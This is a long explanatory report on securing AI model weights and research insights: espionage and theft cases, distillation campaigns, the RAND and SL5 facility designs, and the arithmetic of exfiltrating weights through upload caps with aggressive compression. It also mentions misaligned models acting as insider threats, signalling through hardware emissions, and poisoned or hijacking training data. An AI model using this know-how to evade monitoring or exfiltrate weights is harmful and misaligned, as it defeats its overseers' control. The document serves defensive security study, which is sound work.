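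Once inside, the worm changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010, about a year after the earliest infections Symantec traced. Symantec later found an older version that was in circulation by November 2007, but nobody recognised it as a version of the worm until 2013.

The attackers delayed Iran's uranium enrichment rather than stealing secrets. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, which neither government has formally acknowledged. It also reported that some American officials believed the two countries had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka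 argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

At both sites, people used removable media to carry files between networks that were supposed to be separate. Neither organisation could stop doing this, because a working network needs software, updates and data from elsewhere. An AI training site needs these too, in larger quantities.

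The two cases also suggest that an air gap protects secrets better than it protects machinery. A spy has to get information back out across the gap, which gives defenders a second chance to notice, but a saboteur can put all the instructions in the program before it enters. Someone who wanted to degrade a training run could use the same method. However, both attacks are more than fifteen years old, and a new facility could control removable media far more strictly than either site did.

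### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, relies on two anonymous people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Keeping those systems separate from the messaging service therefore seems to have protected the weights, but it did not protect what staff had written in the forum.

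Executives told employees about the intrusion in April 2023, so the company took at most a few months to discover it. They did not tell the public because no information about customers or partners had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The news came out 15 months later. Without a police investigation, outsiders can do little to check that belief or find out whether the hacker passed the details on.

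After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then still at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI disputes his description of its security and says it dealt with the incident before he joined.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the jury found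 he had stolen more than 2,000 pages. None of these descriptions includes model weights.

While he still worked at Google, Ding discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document said the company only had to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, then adapt it to Chinese conditions. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identity card to make it seem that he was at the office. If so, Google's entry records were wrong because Ding had lent out a valid card. A closed state site would have the same weakness unless guards compared faces with cards.

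In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer. Google told Android Central that it had found the theft through its own investigation and quickly referred it to law enforcement (*Ex-Google employee charged with stealing AI tech, working with Chinese companies*). Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost 22 months after the first upload. Ding gained material for his pitches to investors, but the accounts of the case do not describe him building a supercomputer with it.

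In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out part of the verdict, ruling that the evidence could not show that Ding had such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors had stressed Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, but that came later in 2023.

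The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The August ruling concerned what prosecutors could prove about Ding's intentions, and it leaves open whether any Chinese agency ever saw the files.

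### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of secretly recording conversations at the company. He has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan was not authorized to enter. Staff found it on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. The room had no camera at the time. The company then added one, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to the FBI's account in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

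Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that prosecutors later alleged his laptop held more than 160 hours of audio. They said the recordings covered dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, at least one of them with representatives of a foreign government. They also said he had been in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, and had searched for internal information about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi organisations. His lawyers replied that the government had no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and portrayed him as an overcurious tinkerer.

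The court refused Alfozan bail in October. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that at a hearing in November the judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The week before, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

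OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has publicly shown that the recordings reached anyone else, and the complaint does not explain why he might have wanted them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has cited the case as a warning about espionage, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored.

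A recorder in a meeting room would work just as well at a company whose training machines had no outside connection. SCIFs ban personal electronics to keep out such devices, but the ban depends on guards searching people they work with every day.

### Distillation campaigns

A company that distils a rival's model can copy some of its abilities without entering the rival's systems. The only barriers are the terms of service, limits on where the product is sold, and checks for suspicious accounts.

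OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published figures for three Chinese developers. It accused them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

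- MiniMax, more than 13 million
- Moonshot AI, more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, more than 150,000

Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

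The Chinese government rejected that accusation. DeepSeek had already answered part of it in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, which could include text written by other companies' AI.

Anthropic said it had identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained, because a model may learn more from a small set of well-chosen answers than from millions of routine ones. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

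Distillation does not remove the need for computing power or research either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's efficient training partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. They point out that the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, covered only the final run, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

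### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. The later cases described here do not change that finding, because Ding's conviction concerns designs and software, the charge against Alfozan concerns conversations, and the distillation campaigns took a model's answers.

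Weights have nevertheless leaked from people who had permission to use them. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a model that the French company had not released. Mistral's chief executive confirmed this within days. Both leaks came from outside recipients rather than a break-in at the developer, and any isolated project that sends copies of its model to other agencies runs the same risk.

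### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Most of what has reportedly left AI companies is know-how of some kind, the subject of RAND's 2026 framework for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into methods for training a model, for improving it afterwards and for running it efficiently. They then ask four questions about how exposed an insight is:

- How large and complicated is it?
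- How many people need it for their work?
- Where does it exist: in code, in documents or in someone's memory?
- Can outsiders infer it from the finished product?

Fuchs could describe the essentials of a bomb in a few pages. In AI, a new way of wording prompts may fit in a sentence, while a complete training system can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Ding's material was closer to a complete training system, and he left a trail of uploads as he copied it.

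Weights are large files, which makes them slow to copy through a narrow connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no such "size defense" for insights, because some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest. A company also can't lock an insight in one place. The same training method may exist as code on a laptop, as an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these. The framework's levels of protection therefore apply to the whole organisation, rather than assigning a particular safeguard to each type of insight.

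Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an insight, in nine categories. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit human weaknesses such as careless conversation or a revealing conference talk. The first two security levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect disloyal insiders and separation between parts of the network. The fourth and fifth add the strict vetting and travel limits of a closed site, and may also require buildings shielded to stop electronic signals leaking out. A company might need state help to provide all this.

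The scale for insights builds on the one for weights because a thief who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. An organisation that wants to protect those methods must therefore first protect the weights.

A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but this advantage can disappear quickly if others discover the same idea. An insight may stay valuable for years or for only a few weeks, so a project that restricts its researchers' lives to protect every method will often be guarding ideas that rivals are about to discover.

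Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Courts offer limited protection against this, since they can order the return of files but can't erase what people remember. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over confidential information that xAI said came from its former employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case, without letting xAI amend its complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A closed state project could restrict where its scientists work next, which companies in California largely cannot do, but this would make it harder to recruit them.

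The framework rests on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025 while the others took part separately. They answered yes or no on whether each kind of attack was feasible. Their answers do not show how often such attacks happen or how well the proposed defences would stop them. The Manhattan Project supports their emphasis on people, since all three known sources discussed above worked there legitimately.

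### What the public record leaves out

The public learns of a theft only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it, and both steps can take decades. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer, worked at Oak Ridge and at a related site in Dayton, Ohio, but the public did not learn about him until Russia honoured him in 2007. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes did not identify Oscar Seborer as another Soviet source at Los Alamos until 2019. A 1960 survey of atomic espionage would have missed both men, as well as Hall.

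The public record is also skewed by which cases prosecutors can bring. They need a suspect within reach and evidence they can show in court, so an insider who lives in California and keeps copies on a personal account is far more likely to stand trial than a hacker working for a foreign service. Court cases therefore cannot show whether insiders or remote intruders take more from AI companies. They probably also overrepresent careless thieves, who leave more evidence.

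The absence of a confirmed weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose three thefts have occurred, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of being detected and made public. The chance that the public would have heard of none is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. With ten thefts, it falls to about 20 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows that the lack of reports is much stronger evidence against many thefts than against a few. A thief who published the stolen model would probably be noticed, as happened with Mistral's, but a government that used it quietly might not be.

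Harris and Harris claim that China has penetrated every leading American AI company. The claim is hard to refute because theft can go undetected, but that does not make it true. Someone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful spies could make the same claim about any company.

Successful defences are also missing from the public record. Companies rarely announce that an attack failed, and often do not know that one took place. Historians know of no German or Japanese agent who penetrated the Manhattan Project, so the barriers that failed against Soviet intelligence may have worked against Germany and Japan, which had fewer sympathisers among the scientists. Agent.btz and Stuxnet are famous because they crossed into separated networks, but a network that was never breached leaves no incident for historians to study. Researchers cannot calculate how often air gaps fail, because no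 public source records how many air-gapped networks exist or how many times attackers have tried to enter them.

A closed state project could leave even less public record of breaches, because a government can classify them. The United States knew about Hall for more than 40 years before it released the telegrams that named him.

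## Designs for a disconnected AI facility

The public record of breaches is too limited to show what a disconnected AI facility would need, so designers also rely on experts' judgement of what a capable state could do. RAND gathered much of that judgement for its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later designs build on the study's security levels.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

The RAND study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking a password to seizing the building with troops. RAND looked for a real example of each and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, mainly state services. A company that has only defended against criminals may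 never have prepared for these eight kinds of attack.

The scores are mostly based on a target with basic security, so they show which attacks a state can mount, but not how often those attacks would succeed against a building designed to stop them.

Attackers can get around an air gap through bribery, equipment tampering and physical break-ins. They can also use digital attacks on air-gapped networks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption or stray radio signals. RAND warns that spending on defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another.

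For SL5, the highest level, RAND therefore adds many measures to the isolated network, including these:

- Transfer rules stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.
- The organisation makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source.
- Engineers use mathematical proof to verify key hardware.
- The model takes the same time over every answer, so that an outsider can learn nothing from the timing.
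- Nobody can recover a lost encryption key.
- If a critical fault occurs, staff may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network to diagnose it.

Each of SL5's eight layers of security should hold even if all the others fail. A state may have many zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so can't fix. RAND cites a median of five years before an outsider finds a flaw that an attack developer has already found. An attacker with fifty zero-days could defeat several software defences in one operation.

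The experts disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. No later design has settled this, because that would take an actual attack on a working facility.

### Gaps in existing data-centre standards

RAND's levels help assess a facility's security, but a builder also needs detailed requirements, which existing data centre standards do not supply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared several widely used standards with the needs of AI training and concluded that none was designed for it. The standards concentrate on traffic entering or leaving a site, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the building and may move too fast for ordinary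 monitoring tools to inspect.

During long training runs, engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights, so a thief who cannot reach the finished model may steal a recent checkpoint instead. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to these copies.

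Every server also contains a small management processor that lets administrators restart or repair it remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that this processor works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts up. Malicious code hidden there can survive a complete software reinstall. An air gap keeps outsiders off the management network, but an intruder already inside could use that network to take over many servers.

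Guo and Tomlinson write in their July 2026 draft for NIST that AI data centres lack established security standards. The draft, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, staff and supply chain to other work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and adds protection against state attackers later. Like Harris and Harris, it argues for building security in from the start.

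### The SL5 Standard and its assumed attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has written the most detailed public requirements for such a site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes participants from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government. In March 2026 the group released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard consists of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, the approach the Foundation for American Innovation recommends.

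The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. This plan partly answers the objection that nobody can secure a project within a few months, but it works only if somebody pays for the slow preparations before the need becomes obvious.

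The SL5 Standard assumes the same attacker as RAND's SL5, a group of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion, methods years ahead of public knowledge, and access that their state has built up over decades. The standard goes further than RAND's study by covering research software and the data entering and leaving a model as well as the weights, and by aiming to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It classes a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically against one.

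The main intended user is a company whose AI is close to doing all of its AI research. The Task Force expects such a model to be worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. If so, the company can afford the air gap. A company that depends on subscriptions could not put its best model on a network customers can't reach, especially while competitors were selling theirs.

### The layers of the design

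The outer zone, the SL5 Network, is not connected to any outside network. Researchers write code and run experiments there. The zone contains one or more weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave occupies a single building.

A hardware limit caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, which slows a theft even if nobody notices it. This approach depends on the weights being far larger than the results that staff need to take out. For SL4, RAND suggested limiting a year's total output to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5 per cent. The Task Force has not yet chosen a figure. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

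The rooms follow the US government's construction rules for SCIFs. They have no windows unless a safety code requires one, and people enter through two interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following them in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Shielding around the enclave's racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. This would make it harder for a spy to pick up signals with an antenna, or for an advanced model to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. The SL5 Standard raises the second possibility but does not claim that anyone has observed it.

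Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the top level, called custodians, may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve important operations on the weights.

Pairing would reduce the 64 per cent chance of a leak at Nevo's imaginary company, which had 50 employees and was 98 per cent confident in each. If a theft needs two disloyal people, the chance that the staff includes at least two is about 26 per cent:

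1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 0.26

Two disloyal employees would also have to work together on the right task. If people's loyalties are independent, the chance that both members of any given pair are disloyal is only 0.02², or 0.04 per cent. A foreign service could undermine that assumption by recruiting two friends, so managers should rotate the pairs and never let staff choose their own partners.

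### Following one job through the facility

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a large collection of chemistry papers would make a model better at planning experiments.

The papers cross the air gap first, arriving in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where software searches them for hostile content. An attacker might have planted text that gives a hidden behaviour to any model trained on it, or instructions meant to hijack any model that reads it. The software quarantines whatever looks suspicious, and people review all or a sample of the quarantined material. Material that isn't quarantined moves to the internal systems.

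The Task Force acknowledges that no available method reliably detects hostile content from a sophisticated attacker. People cannot screen the data themselves because there is too much of it. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 12,000 years to read ten terabytes of plain English text, at about six bytes a word. The SL5 Standard therefore asks organisations to record which version of the detector checked each item, so that they can screen it again when a better detector appears, although a model may already have trained on the data by then.

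Next the researcher writes code for the test, using outside software libraries that also have to cross the gap. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used AI library, with a malicious package called torchtriton. A sealed site that had copied in the compromised version would have brought the malicious code inside.

The researcher can try out unreviewed code on the SL5 Network, in confined machines with few privileges. Code that will access the weights must first pass testing and then receive a digital signature, which lets a machine confirm that the approved version has not changed. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave, so a mistake in the test script would send the researcher back through testing and signing, whereas an ordinary laboratory might fix it in minutes. The researcher would also lose some familiar tools. RAND notes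 that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fails even its SL3 rules, because it gives users full access to the weights.

The signed code then runs in the enclave. Data reaches the AI chip in encrypted form, and only the chip can decrypt it. The chip encrypts its output before sending it to the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip. An intruder who took over the host would therefore see only encrypted data. The chips also verify one another's identities before they exchange information.

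Finally, the result leaves the enclave through the capped connection. A table of test scores is only a few kilobytes, so it passes easily. Longer outputs need trimming. Staff can delete the model's intermediate reasoning, combine many results into one, or export only a plan for an experiment that a less capable model then carries out on the SL5 Network.

The cap does little to protect algorithmic insights, because they can be as short as the table of scores. The air gap and the rules for staff have to protect them instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some measures of this kind would take years to prepare.

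The scores are now on the SL5 Network, which is still sealed. If a ministry elsewhere needs them, they have to cross the outer gap as well. Version 0.1 gives detailed rules for bringing data in, but it has no comparable procedure for sending results out, which a state project would need.

### Chips, drives and people

The facility's AI chips are all made elsewhere, and a saboteur who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other defences. The SL5 Standard calls for X-rays, electrical tests and counterfeit checks, and for tests of security features on a sample of the chips. Sampling is more likely to find a common fault than a rare one. If 20 chips in a delivery of 10,000 had a backdoor, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 18 per cent of the time, and the testers would still have to recognise the backdoor. IAPS adds that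 independent researchers struggle to study AI chips because chipmakers keep their designs secret.

Physical drives carry anything too large for the capped connection, such as a copy of a model being moved between enclaves. The contents are encrypted, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. A drive could still bring in malware, as a flash drive did with Agent.btz. Under RAND's SL3 rules, at most 20 people can copy the full weights, and several of them, including a senior executive, must approve each copy.

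Staff enter and leave the facility every day and can carry out information in their memories. The Task Force proposes screening them with a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The top two levels of screening add interviews with the applicant and with references, and the organisation repeats the process every 13 to 18 months, with custodians screened most often. But a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor people.

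The Task Force doubts that private vetting is enough against a leading state, and says organisations may need government help or new legal powers. It has similar doubts about inspection. Under version 0.1, a site's own security chief certifies that the site meets the rules, whereas a government would send an accreditor.

These are the clearest advantages a state project would have over a private one, but they are limited. Fuchs reached Los Alamos after one government accepted another's assurance about him, and IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

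### Working across several sites

The SL5 Network can link several sites, such as a data centre in the desert and an office in San Francisco, so researchers would not have to live near the machines. But data then travels along cables outside the secure buildings, so the network is less isolated than the term "air gap" suggests.

To protect this traffic, the SL5 Standard requires at least two encryption devices in a row on each link, from different suppliers. A spy who knows a secret flaw in one device must still get past the other. The protection is weaker if both suppliers buy the same component or use the same faulty code. The Task Force lists as an open question whether any number of such devices can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

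The rules are stricter for the weights. No network may directly connect two enclaves, which conflicts with the way companies now train their largest models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. The chips in a single rack of Nvidia's Rubin system have a combined bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second, according to VentureBeat. Couriers with encrypted drives would be far too slow to replace such connections.

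The Task Force concedes that training across several sites may be infeasible under its rules. It suggests one speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Each site would train separately and exchange its corrections with the others once a day on physical drives. If this fails, a state that wants the largest possible model will have to supply one building with enough electricity and chips to train it.

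### RAND's data centres for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility with the narrower purpose of running trained models for users such as national security agencies and emergency services. Like the SL5 Standard, the design is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Questions have to travel in and answers have to travel out, so each needs its own one-way path. The outbound diode would pass a piece of the weights just as it would an answer, so the rest of the system must ensure that only answers reach it. RAND relies on formally verified protocols for this, meaning protocols that engineers have mathematically proved to meet their specifications.

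Such proofs become harder as a system grows or changes. RAND's design therefore gives each component as few features as possible and keeps the software fixed. A research laboratory could not work this way, because its staff constantly revise their code. RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

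RAND says builders can construct these centres today from proven technology, though two years earlier it had judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The change is smaller than it looks, because a centre that only runs finished models avoids many of the hardest problems of a training site. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so there is not yet a working example to support the claim.

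Such a centre also depends on good security elsewhere. If a spy copies the weights at the site that trains the model, the centre can't keep them from the spy's government. It could still keep users' questions secret and stop anyone from tampering with the answers.

### What is ready and what needs new chips

Builders could start on much of the SL5 Standard now. Governments already construct shielded SCIFs, and the requirements for encryption devices use an existing certification scheme. RAND suggests that limited-bandwidth cables could enforce a cap on outgoing data. But the Task Force has yet to decide how much shielding a rack needs, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

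The chips are the main technical obstacle. The design depends on confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data even while the chip is processing it. According to Irregular, an AI security company, this hardware can also prove which code it is running, so outsiders can check that the code does not copy or leak the data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for routine use on AI chips.

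The problem was only partly solved by March 2026. The SL5 Standard reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory, whereas the Task Force wants the AI chip to control this itself. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Nvidia's newer Rubin racks extend encryption across the whole rack, according to VentureBeat. This helps against someone who taps the connections between chips, but it would not by itself stop someone from opening a chip and reading its memory.

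Even with signed code, an intruder might still leak the weights by running approved operations in a particular order, though each operation is harmless alone. One remedy is a chip that checks the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a design researchers proposed in 2024. Another is to merge many small operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. This needs no help from chip makers but creates more work for programmers.

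Security features have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, and the Task Force says they take years to develop. The 2028 or 2029 target therefore depends partly on whether chip makers agree well before then to include them.

The Task Force gives no price for a complete site. The drawbacks it describes are mostly delays and inconvenience, such as slower changes to code and smaller outputs. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this sort, both on how much they would reduce productivity and on how much protection they would provide.

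### Whether anyone has built one

No organisation appears to have announced a facility built or tested to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology says the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. It also thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. A government could have built something similar in secret, but there is no public evidence of this.

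Nobody could fully certify a building against version 0.1, because the document omits the measures that organisations can adopt quickly and leaves important numbers blank. Other public work is at a similarly early stage. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes using a method for analysing complex systems to plan an AI data centre's defence against a state. Comer and Young found that they needed subject experts to refine the plan accurately. Their slides describe the work as conceptual engineering, the stage before detailed design.

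A finished facility would also be hard to test. RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, giving it employee credentials and the system's design, and letting it try to reach the weights. Such a team could find many faults, but it would lack the staff, time and money of a leading state. A facility could therefore pass every test and still fail against the attacker it was designed to stop.

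## How fast a model could leak through a narrow connection

The hardware cap on outgoing data in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on model weights being very large. In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a strict upload limit might keep the weights from getting out even if an intruder had taken over every server running the model.

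### How long a theft would take

The time needed to copy a model out is a simple division:

time = compressed size ÷ usable outgoing rate

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) and a thief can use 1 megabit per second of the site's connection. Copying them would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table compares this with a slower connection and with smaller files.

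| What leaves the site | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 25 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
| A note on a training method | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds |

The longer a theft takes, the more time defenders have to notice it. If they have a fixed chance p of detecting it each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for T days is (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 per cent, the thief has a 39 per cent chance of getting the full weights out over the faster connection. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 raises that to 94 per cent. Over the slower connection, the chance is only 0.3 per cent even with compression.

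These percentages depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured for a real facility. If p is 0.1 per cent a day, the 93-day theft would succeed 91 per cent of the time, but at 5 per cent a day it would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. p also depends on the sending rate, because a thief who sends less each day is harder to notice. When p is small, (1 − p)^T is close to e^(−pT), so if halving the rate halves p and doubles T, the thief gains nothing by slowing down. Slowing down does help if the alarm goes off only above some threshold. Compression helps in either case because it reduces the amount of data that has to cross.

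A model stolen slowly may also be obsolete by the time the theft is complete. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish leaks that are too fast for people to stop, those that take days or weeks and leave time to respond, and those so slow that the model may lose its value first. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months. If that pace continued, rivals could train an equivalent model with about a fifth of the original computation by the end of a 1.6-year theft.

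RAND suggests an SL4 cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is about 13 kilobits per second for a one-terabyte model. At that rate, an uncompressed copy would take 20 years to cross, but a copy compressed 16 times, to 6.25 per cent of the original size, would take 15 months. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to know how small a useful copy can be.

### How small a stolen copy can be

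AI companies routinely compress their models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much further a thief could therefore compress a model.

The researchers began with Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 54.9 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. A network of random numbers given the same retraining scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the compressed model must have kept knowledge from the original.

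This compression is about 14-fold when measured against the usual 16 bits per parameter, though Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold. It also damaged the model more than the MMLU scores suggest. The model's average error in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it cannot show whether a model that has lost this much could still finish a long programming task.

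Qwen2-7B, a larger model, did worse. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 at about 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of less retraining. A state that had just stolen a frontier model could afford far more retraining than either model received.

The paper's higher compression estimates go beyond these tests. It suggests that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold. This estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully test the compressed model's abilities. In another family of models, the match was closer for larger models, which is some reason to expect frontier models to compress well. The 16-fold result is better supported. *How Does LLM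 Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, had already reported it.

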